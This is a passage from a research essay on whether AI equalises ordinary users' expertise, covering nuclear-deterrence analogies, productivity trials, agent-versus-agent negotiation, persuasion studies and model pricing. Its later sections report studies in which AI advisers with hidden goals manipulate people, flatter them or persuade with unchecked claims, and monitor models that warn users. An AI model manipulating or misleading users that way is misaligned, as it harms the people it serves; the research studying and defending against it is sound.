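Another objection is that AI progress has no visible threshold. A nuclear strike is a single event, and even a secret nuclear test leaves traces. American and British aircraft confirmed the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles from the air, though some officials in Washington still doubted the result. Modern War Institute points out that there is no equivalent way to detect superintelligence. A leading state could expand its computing power in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an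 attack.

Delaney gives two replies. The first is that vague limits can deter. Russia's leaders do not know which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down a jet, but they still have reason to be careful. The second is that sabotage can start small, so the leader can learn from early cyberattacks where the limit is. Both replies work better if the two sides roughly agree about how close the project is to the limit. Everyone can see a jet cross a border, but a rival watching an AI laboratory might misjudge its progress and strike over a false alarm or wait until it was too late.

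Even if the threat worked, it would be a threat between states. Ordinary users can't sabotage a data centre, and those who rely on a subscription could lose their service if somebody else did.

### States without nuclear weapons

Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a frontier AI developer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that such countries can't match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry and need only "enough capacity" to keep their choices open. This resembles the idea of sufficiency in nuclear strategy, that a state needs enough weapons to deter an attack, even if its rivals have more.

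Their nearest equivalent to a nuclear threat is refusing to supply something. Chatham House suggests that a country could become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, such as chip fabrication or advanced components. The Netherlands already has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But refusing to sell hurts the seller too, and customers can start looking for other suppliers the first time it happens. The threat therefore takes effect more slowly than a nuclear one and may weaken with use.

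The survival condition is a problem because many of these countries' armed forces rely partly on foreign models and hardware, which Tech Policy Press warns the suppliers could withdraw. An essay on European AI in Lawfare proposes that each country in a coalition should have at least one organisation, such as a laboratory or company, that can build and adapt open-source models. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that a country needs more than that. It recommends import deals for the best foreign models, with less advanced domestic ones as a reserve, because countries should worry about falling behind in the AI they use. If Leicht is right, how much AI is "enough" for a national economy depends on what its competitors have, whereas a small nuclear arsenal can deter a rival with a much larger one.

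### What the analogy offers an individual

The tenant with a chatbot has no retaliatory threat. She can sue, complain to a regulator or post a bad review, but a landlord with hundreds of flats can absorb all of these. Any force her lawsuit has comes from the court, and the landlord can use the same court against her. Workers or tenants who act together can threaten a strike, but that threat doesn't depend on AI.

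For an individual, then, the analogy supports at most sufficient defence, meaning a system good enough to make an opponent's action fail or not worth taking. This is weaker protection than a second strike. An attacker's cities stay just as vulnerable to 15 warheads however many missiles the attacker adds, but a defence has to stop whatever the opponent sends, so the level needed tends to rise as the opponent improves.

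It rises less where the task has a ceiling. If a lease contains one illegal clause and the tenant's model finds it, a better model on the landlord's side can't make the clause legal. Share trading may have no such ceiling.

The survival condition also applies to her, and a downloaded model meets it better than a subscription does. Even then, the landlord may have an answer, such as moving the dispute to a point her model handles poorly.

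### Stability among a few owners

Nuclear deterrence also developed while few states had the weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, export controls and American security guarantees helped keep the number down. Anyone who uses the nuclear case to argue that widespread AI would be stable has to explain why stability would survive without those limits.

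In a 1981 paper, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely, because even a small arsenal makes leaders cautious. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations control the weapons, and that their habits and interests may lead them to favour preventive war, fail to build forces that can survive an attack, or cause accidents. The two published their debate as a book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, in 1995. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 fits Waltz's view, but it also fits Sagan's if the world has been lucky, which the record of near-accidents makes hard to rule out.

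The risk that concerns Sagan grows with the number of owners. If each owner has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a disaster, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 0.9% with nine owners and about 63% with 1,000. Waltz's argument also assumes that every owner can be identified and located and has a great deal to lose, which is true of governments but not of anonymous groups. Dangerous AI capabilities could reach many more owners than nuclear weapons have, since private companies build the models and some publish the parameters. That is a reason to restrict AI that can cause mass harm, but not AI that explains a lease, which millions of tenants can use without threatening anyone.

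## Experiments in which everyone gets the same AI tool

How much a chatbot helps a tenant depends partly on how well she uses it. To test how much the user matters, researchers have given people of different ability the same AI tool and compared them with similar people who work without it. Everyone with access gets the same model, so Karpathy's dynamic range is zero by design, and any remaining gap comes from the users.

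### Raising the floor and multiplying

AI raises the floor if the weakest users gain most from it, and it multiplies existing skill if the strongest gain most. Suppose two people working alone score 30 and 60 on a task. If a chatbot lifts their scores to 65 and 75, the gap falls from 30 points to 10. If it instead raises each score by half, to 45 and 90, the gap grows to 45.

AI is likely to raise the floor when it can do most of the task itself. Someone who pastes in the question and copies out the answer gets the model's score, however little she knows. AI is more likely to multiply existing skill when users have to decide what to ask, notice mistakes and choose which suggestions to follow, because people who are already good at the work tend to do these things better. Karpathy's argument for ordinary users assumes that AI mostly raises the floor.

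### Early results from office work

That expectation comes largely from two studies. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't yet. The economist Alex Imas, a co-author of *Organizing Intelligence*, summarises their results in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 15% on average and by 30% to 35% among less experienced workers. Highly skilled workers gained very little, and in some cases the quality of their work fell slightly.

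Novices may have gained so much because the tool passed on what their best colleagues knew. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that this explanation fits the study's evidence. If so, the best workers got little help and lost part of their advantage over colleagues, while their employer gained a tool that contained some of their know-how.

*Generative AI in Action* also reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. An AI assistant improved how staff dealt with customers but did not make them more likely to solve the problem, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. If the gap between workers narrows in this way, it is partly because the best ones get worse.

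In the second study, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. In the published version, which covers 453 people, ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Weaker writers gained most, so differences between participants shrank.

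Results were more mixed in an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that GPT-4 could handle, performance rose by about 43% among consultants who had started in the lower half and 17% among those in the upper half. But on work beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they relied on confidently worded but wrong answers, as Imas explains. To benefit, consultants had to work out for themselves which kind of task they were facing.

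### Advice for Kenyan business owners

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. A randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The experiment lasted five months and measured revenues and profits, so it tested whether the advice improved business results.

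The assistant had no detectable effect on average. According to the published version, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The difference between the two groups is better established than either figure, since the paper reports the gain more tentatively than the loss, and an earlier draft put the loss at 8%.

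Otis and colleagues found that the stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed. The study found no sign that the stronger owners' results came from asking better questions.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the same AI assistant gives three shopkeepers the same ten suggestions. Six would each add $10 to weekly profit, and four would each cut it by $15. The first shopkeeper follows all ten, and her profit doesn't change. The second has good judgement, adopts five of the good ideas and one of the bad ones, and gains $35 a week. The third adopts three of each and loses $15 a week.

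This is a serious problem for the claim that cheap expertise makes people more equal. A lawyer can recognise a bad legal argument because she already knows the law, but the tenants who most need a chatbot are the least able to check its answers, as was the case for the client at the university housing clinic.

### A business problem in Argentina

The largest recent trial found that AI gave weaker performers a large boost. Between September and November 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from an imaginary boss. They had to read several sources, diagnose a problem in the business and reply with a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Most earlier studies compared people in the same occupation, whose education tends to be similar. This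 one compared people who had completed more than half of a postsecondary degree with people who had completed less than half or had stopped after high school.

Scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's results vary. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 higher. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 and the more educated group's by 0.83, which narrowed the gap to 0.14.

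If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group, a randomly chosen person from the less educated group would outscore one from the more educated group about 35% of the time without AI and 46% of the time when both have it. The less educated person would therefore keep some of her gain even after everyone had adopted AI, because the more educated person improves less. The more educated person would win less often, despite doing better work than before.

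Access to the tool also mattered more than education. The less educated participants with AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the more educated participants without it.

The gap did not close completely. The chat logs show that both groups got a lot of help, but the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work somewhat better, which may explain the remaining gap. Heavy users of the assistant did well even when they put in little effort of their own. This suggests that GPT-4.1 could do most of this task alone.

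### Does the narrowing survive open-ended work?

The Argentine and Kenyan trials both dealt with business problems and used similar models, yet they gave opposite results. The Argentine participants had everything they needed on the screen, and graders scored a written reply, so a plausible diagnosis was enough. The Kenyan owners had to decide what their problem was, judge advice from a model that had no direct information about their shop, and spend their own money acting on it. The trials also differed in country, length and participants, so the more open-ended task in Kenya may not explain the whole difference.

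A smaller trial falls between them. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. The students chose what to ask and when to move on. In the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

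Students with high grades or prior knowledge of the subject did not gain detectably more than other students. Skill at using AI, the ability to write a clear request, filter the answers and check them, did predict the gain. Beginners with this skill benefited a great deal, much more than beginners without it. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. A simple map of the topics to cover seemed to help, especially among students who were poor at using AI, though the evidence for that was weak.

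If the finding is right, one kind of inequality replaces another in open-ended work. Ordinary users might prefer the new kind, since prompting may be quicker to learn than law or engineering. But the trial is weak evidence for this. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine out of the group with it, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable by the time they sat the exam. Anand and Idan also describe the key skill as self-assessed in one place and inferred from behaviour in another.

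These trials suggest that AI often narrows performance gaps when it can produce a finished answer, but does so much less reliably when users have to choose among its suggestions. Imas also finds that equalising effects prevail in the literature, with notable exceptions. But most of those studies use tasks with a clear brief, which an unsupervised user with a real dispute rarely has.

### What is left when the tool is taken away

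A subscriber such as Lynn White, the tenant in Long Beach, could lose her chatbots at any time, so it matters what users can do without them. Cruces and colleagues tested this by asking all participants follow-up questions without the assistant. Less educated participants who had used AI scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. They still scored 0.20 lower than the more educated users, so most of the narrowing of the education gap depended on having the tool.

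*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes another experiment, a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable harm in the exam.

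Software engineers learning a new programming library showed a similar pattern in a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin. The 52 participants took a quiz afterwards, and those who had used AI scored 50%, against 67% for the others. The AI users who did well had mostly asked it for explanations or asked about concepts, while those who did badly tended to have it do the work.

A tenant who will face one eviction in her life may not care whether she learns any housing law. A small business that uses AI for its accounts every month has more reason to worry about relying on it, because its bargaining position weakens if it can no longer do the accounts any other way.

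### Agents are harder to test

Most of these tools answer questions or complete text. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found only such first-generation tools in the productivity studies it reviewed. Agents could reduce the user's role or make good instructions more valuable.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how AI affects the speed of experienced programmers (METR, 2026). Its first trial, in early 2025, randomised tasks instead of people, so each of the 16 developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, when more of them were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. AI cut the time per task by 18%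 for the ten who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error include no effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. As AI becomes more useful, the people who benefit most may stop volunteering for experiments that take it away, which makes the benefit harder to measure. The developers also had a median of ten years' experience, so the trial provides little evidence about beginners.

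The best clue about how beginners do with agents comes from usage records. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Programming experience mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knows exactly what a script should do may therefore do nearly as well as a programmer, while someone who understands neither accounts nor code does much worse.

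The tool seems to raise the performance of people who are weak in one skill, while people who are strong in another keep their advantage. This is weaker evidence than a trial would give, because Anthropic sells the product and its own model rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. A user may look more expert just because the session went smoothly.

### Knowing how is not the same as being able to

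Physical work is a harder test, because the user has to carry out what the model describes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants worked on a series of hands-on laboratory tasks without human guidance. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

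Only nine people finished in total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It does show that most beginners still could not do the work when they had access to models that score well on written biology tests. The argument that AI gives ordinary users cheap expertise is therefore weaker for tasks that involve more than producing a document. The result also means that a model's test scores are a poor guide to how much harm an unskilled person could do with it, though this might differ with newer models.

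### From a task to a livelihood

The Argentine participants spent an average of 21 minutes on the experiment, and everyone did the same task. In real workplaces, juniors and seniors do different work. Guy Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that AI may therefore help senior workers more overall, even if it helps juniors more at any fixed task. He cites suggestive evidence that predicted gains are larger in occupations that need more expertise, and firm records in which junior employment falls after firms adopt AI.

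Suppose a junior lawyer spends all day on document review and a partner spends all day on strategy. A tool that lets anyone review documents makes the junior faster but also easier to replace. The partner can now have the review done more cheaply, and so may earn more without using the tool.

Trials also give the tool to people who might never have used it otherwise, and sometimes train them to use it. Imas cites a survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. If the people who would gain most are slow to start, the gap can grow even when everyone has equal access.

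Most of the trials score people against a fixed standard, not against each other. A partial exception is a university debating competition, where AI helped the more able participants more, according to Cruces and colleagues' summary of a 2024 paper by Roldan. Contests can also change once everyone has the tool. An employer who receives 200 equally polished applications may go back to choosing by degree or personal connections, which would cancel the less educated applicant's improvement. A landlord may also have a better model than his tenant, as well as a better lawyer, and only experiments with unequal models can test the effect of that.

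None of these trials shows who gains financially. When customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, the benefit could go to them as higher wages, to the firm as profit or to customers as lower prices. MIT News quotes Whitney Zhang saying that higher wages for low-paid workers would have very different implications from higher wages for those who already earn a lot, and that future research has to find out which happens. An Alibaba trial of an agentic system, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), shows why this is hard to learn from an experiment. It lasted 17 days, and workers received their usual credit for a chat whether they or the AI handled it, but an employer might set different rates once the experiment is over.

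Income gaps could widen even as skill gaps narrow. In the model from *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI makes individual skill less scarce, and value moves to assets that far fewer people own. The model can produce either more or less inequality, depending on the technology and market structure.

The models in these trials are also out of date or soon will be, and better models could make the user's judgement less important. In the shopkeeper example, an owner who followed all ten suggestions earned nothing, and one with perfect judgement earned $60. If nine of the ten were good, those owners would earn $75 and $90, so the gap would shrink from $60 to $15. A repeat of the Kenyan trial with a 2026 model might therefore find gains for the weaker owners too.

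As models improve, people may also give them harder problems, where mistakes are again common and judgement matters as much as before. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which inequality can move first one way and then the other as AI improves. A new trial on an old task would not detect this, because it would measure how well the model now does work that its users may no longer find difficult.

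## Experiments in which one side has the stronger AI

A few researchers have given one side a better model than the other and measured what the weaker side lost. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic ran a one-week market in December 2025 in which its staff traded their own belongings. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an AI agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted adverts, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

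Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods only for deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't know which market counted until the end. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

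For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average sale price of $20.05. They are 22% and 20% of the median price of $12.00, but the lower percentages are probably fairer because a few expensive items may account for much of the dollar difference. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

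These estimates are imprecise. Anthropic's reported p-values imply a 95% range of roughly $0.25 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. The comparison also covers only completed deals, so if Opus was better at finding promising trades, haggling skill explains less of the difference. And Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the better one gets better deals.

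The price advantage comes almost entirely from having a better model than the other side. If both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the seller's $2.68 advantage and the buyer's $2.45 advantage nearly cancel out. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The extra deals could be a net gain, since a trade normally benefits both parties, but some Opus agents may only have reached an item before a Haiku agent did.

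### Why the losers did not notice

Participants later rated their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. They found deals by Opus and Haiku equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but with so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. The survey therefore gives no sign that people noticed the disadvantage, though some may have.

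One likely reason is that prices vary so much anyway. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other, and they sold for $3.64 more on average through Opus. The p-value implies that this difference had a standard deviation of about $9 across items. A seller would have to sell about 50 items twice, once through each model, to detect the average difference by the usual statistical standards. Participants made about five deals each in the market that counted. A company with thousands of sales could easily run such a test, so a hidden disadvantage is more likely to last for an ordinary user than for an incumbent.

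Telling the agent to bargain hard did not clearly help. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

### Weak sellers lost more than weak buyers

In an earlier simulation with older models, how much the weaker side lost depended heavily on whether it was buying or selling. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The table compares how three weaker models and DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, did against DeepSeek-R1. It covers the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

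| Weaker model | Change in price received as seller | Change in price paid as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −14.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | −7.6% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) | −6.9% | +1.1% |

On average, weak sellers sold for about 9.5% less and weak buyers paid about 2% more. The effect on profit can be much larger. If a dealer bought a car for $16,000 and would normally sell it for $18,800, a 9.5% lower price would cut the profit from $2,800 to about $1,000.

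The retail price probably explains part of the difference between the roles, because it limits what a buyer can pay. When DeepSeek-R1 was on both sides, the buyer got an average discount of about 6%, so a buyer who got no discount would pay only about 6.5% more. A weak seller could lose its whole margin. In Project Deal, which had no retail prices, the two effects were about the same size.

A posted price may therefore protect weak buyers, as long as shops don't raise it because they expect haggling. But some buyer agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. Ordinary users also sell things, including their own work, and then they seldom have a posted price to protect them.

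### The size of the gain and who gets it

A deal creates a joint gain if the goods are worth more to the buyer than they cost the seller. The two sides have to divide that gain, and they can waste some of it by ordering the wrong quantity or failing to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measured the waste and the division in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller could make each unit for $30 and the buyer could resell it for $60, but only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low.

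When both sides used the same model, the flagship models captured 98.9% of the possible gain and the companies' weakest models 91.0%. The weakest models also accepted contracts that would lose one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, which the flagships never did. But the flagships took more rounds to agree, so if each round of delay reduces the gain, the flagships and the weakest models both keep about 65% of it. Liang and Xu treat that reduction as a stress test, since a round between two AI agents takes only seconds.

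Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The total gain hardly changed, but buyer and seller divided it differently. The table gives the buyer's share.

| | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Using the weaker model against GPT-5.2 lost a buyer about 3 percentage points and a seller about 14. The contract had no posted price, so a price ceiling can't be the only reason sellers with weaker models lose more. GPT-5.2 also held out longer than GPT-5-mini when selling.

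When one side upgrades to a stronger AI agent, the other can end up worse off even if the deal becomes more valuable overall. Suppose a deal could be worth up to $100. Two weak agents get $91 out of it and split that evenly, so each side gets $45.50. If one side upgrades, the total might rise to $97 while the other side's share falls to 35%, or about $34.

Patience affected the split more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after a one-round delay, and told both agents both numbers. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer was more patient and about 26% when the seller was. A landlord who can leave a flat empty for a month has a similar advantage over someone who needs a home by Friday.

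Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the split, but all the factors in that analysis together explained only about 15% of the total variation. The analysis also used negotiations in which both sides had the same model, so it can't measure the effect of one side having a stronger model.

A renter in a hurry can also tell her agent to bargain as if she had plenty of time. But the agents in the experiment took each other's stated patience as given, while a real landlord may not believe the renter's agent, or may already know when her current lease ends.

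The model's maker mattered too. When Alibaba's flagship model sold to the other two companies' flagships, it kept only 27% of the gain, although it was nearly as good as them at creating value. A user who chose an agent by its general test scores could miss this weakness.

### AI against expert persuaders

Both parties to a negotiation can have an agent, but people who chat with a campaigner or fundraiser usually have no help, and the contest is between those who want to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one persuader is an AI system in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The work came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated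 it again.

Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

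The AI systems seem to have won by writing much more than the debaters. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly could not tell when they were being misled.

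Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

Persuasive AI could help small organisations, because a charity that cannot afford a team of canvassers might be able to afford a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but warn that the richest actors may get the best systems first. Even if everyone had equal access, developers would still decide which positions their models will argue for. A well-funded campaign may also reach far more people, even if its model is no more persuasive than anyone else's.

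### An assistant that warns the person being persuaded

A personal AI assistant might protect people by reading along and warning them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people who made decisions with the help of an AI adviser, such as whom to hire or where to invest. Some advisers had a hidden goal, for instance to sell a fund with high fees. Participants made the choice these advisers were steering them towards 65.4% of the time. When a second, weaker model watched the conversation and sent private warnings, that fell to 30.4%. Some participants would probably have made the same choice without any manipulation, so not all of the remaining 30.4% is due to the adviser. The warnings also made people follow honest advisers less often, by 8.6 percentage points.

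The researchers then ran thousands of simulations in which a weak AI model played the person. Without protection, manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of cases, compared with 13.5% with a weak protector and 10.8% with a protector as capable as the manipulator. The weak protector gave almost 90% of the benefit of the strong one. Even for a modest model, noticing a sales trick may be easier than resisting it alone.

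This is encouraging for people who can't afford the best system, but Wachowiak and colleagues also found that individual AI models predict human decisions poorly. In both experiments the adviser could not see the warnings, but a company could practise against a popular protective assistant and learn to get round it.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, found a smaller effect. Their 150 participants planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands and slipped in suggestions they hadn't asked for. People went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time without protection and 53.7% of the time when an assistant showed warnings they could dismiss. When they had to write a reply to each warning, the rate was 63.0%, not clearly different from the rate without protection.

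Explaining the tricks in advance had no significant effect either, though the experiment had only about 30 people in each group and could have missed a moderate effect. In a political setting, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation does help.

Four in five of Poonsiriwong and colleagues' participants never flagged a manipulative message. The dismissable warnings changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation, so a protective assistant may work even when the user doesn't notice the manipulation. But neither assistant faced the open, fact-heavy persuasion that worked so well for Hackenburg and colleagues. An assistant that looks for hidden motives may find nothing to flag in a stream of claims, and neither experiment tested one that checks the claims themselves.

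### Do the losses keep growing?

In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, losses grew with the capability gap. The weakest seller lost about twice as much as the best of the three weaker sellers, and in a separate test of six Qwen models, the larger ones generally got better deals. But the loss in any single deal is limited. If a buyer refuses to pay more than $100 for something she could have got for $80, she loses at most $20, however good the seller's model is.

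That limit holds only if her agent keeps to it. DeepSeek-R1 went over the buyer's budget in under 2% of negotiations, but the smaller Qwen model in the table did so in about 12%. A user therefore needs a model good enough to follow her instructions, and once she has one, extra capability on the other side matters less. Within the limit, the capability gap still affects how much each side gets. The experiments include too few pairs of models to show whether that effect levels off, as some contest functions predict, or keeps growing.

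A household that bought $10,000 of goods a year through a weak agent would lose $200 at the 2% loss rate in Zhu and colleagues' simulation and about $1,200 at the 12% rate in Project Deal. Whether a better agent is worth buying depends on its price.

A small business has more to lose. A shop that makes $5 profit on every $100 of sales and spends $70 on stock would lose 28% of its profit if it paid 2% more for that stock. It would then have less money to invest, including in a better AI model, so the loss could compound.

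Most of these experiments had low stakes. Project Deal was a friendly market between colleagues, the donations came from a £1 bonus, and the agents in the two negotiation simulations had no real money. People selling a house would probably check their agent's work more carefully. Project Deal also compared only two models, both from the same developer.

Being able to go elsewhere may matter even more. In the supply-chain simulation, agents that failed to agree got nothing and had no other partner. Project Deal's participants couldn't replace their agent or veto a deal. A shopper can usually ask a second shop for a quote, and competition between the shops limits her loss even if both have better models than she does. A tenant fighting an eviction, however, has to deal with the landlord she already has.

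## Prices, model gaps and laboratory records: what money buys and whether a lead grows

In Project Deal, people got the weaker agent by chance. Outside an experiment, a landlord has a better model than his tenant if he pays more or can get one that she can't. His advantage depends on prices and on how quickly cheap models catch up with expensive ones. The companies that build the models are also ahead of all users, and they may be able to use their lead in AI to extend it.

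### What the expensive models add

In April 2025 Karpathy thought that even Bill Gates used the same model as everybody else. By October 2026 prices varied widely. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with data, used models priced from $0.40 to $50 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes). A standard run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task. With GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it cost 5.5 cents, less than a hundredth as much. The cost also depended on the agent's set-up. One way of condensing its working notes raised the cost of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, from $0.34 to $2.67 per task, because the agent kept rechecking its work.

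AI models can differ much less in results than in price. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had several of them break into simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a Wired report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives at $17 to $46 per attempt, while DeepSeek's open-weight model met 73% at $2 to $3.

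The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where a model had to get through one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. A DeepSeek user could spend the savings on perhaps ten more attempts, which would help with objectives the model had missed by bad luck but not with those beyond its ability. OpenAI also offered the stronger model only to approved customers, so most people could not have bought it.

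Buyers can also pay for a model to think longer about each problem. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested how much this helps on five coding tasks. On four of them, the agent nearly always succeeded regardless of thinking effort, with one exception. When given only the original bug report, it succeeded 47% of the time at the lowest effort and 99% at high effort. Rewriting the report as a structured specification worked just as well as raising the effort, with a success rate of 99.6% across ten versions. Users who understand the problem well enough can write such a specification at no cost.

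Longer thinking has a limit on hard tasks too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that further training can make a model able to do tasks that it could not do before with any amount of thinking. Extra money therefore buys little on easy tasks, which every model can do, or on tasks that no model on sale can do. It matters most for the tasks in between, which change as models improve.

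### Cheaper answers and a more expensive frontier

The price of any fixed level of AI performance falls quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, looked for the lowest price at which AI models could reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats one of Epoch's examples. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the price of DNA sequencing fell only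 a quarter as fast.

The price of a capability falls fastest when it is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of matching a record score drops by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Those rates are equivalent to falls of about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Epoch suggests that developers may charge extra while nobody else has the capability, and that competition and better engineering then bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall is a reduction in the developer's profit margin.

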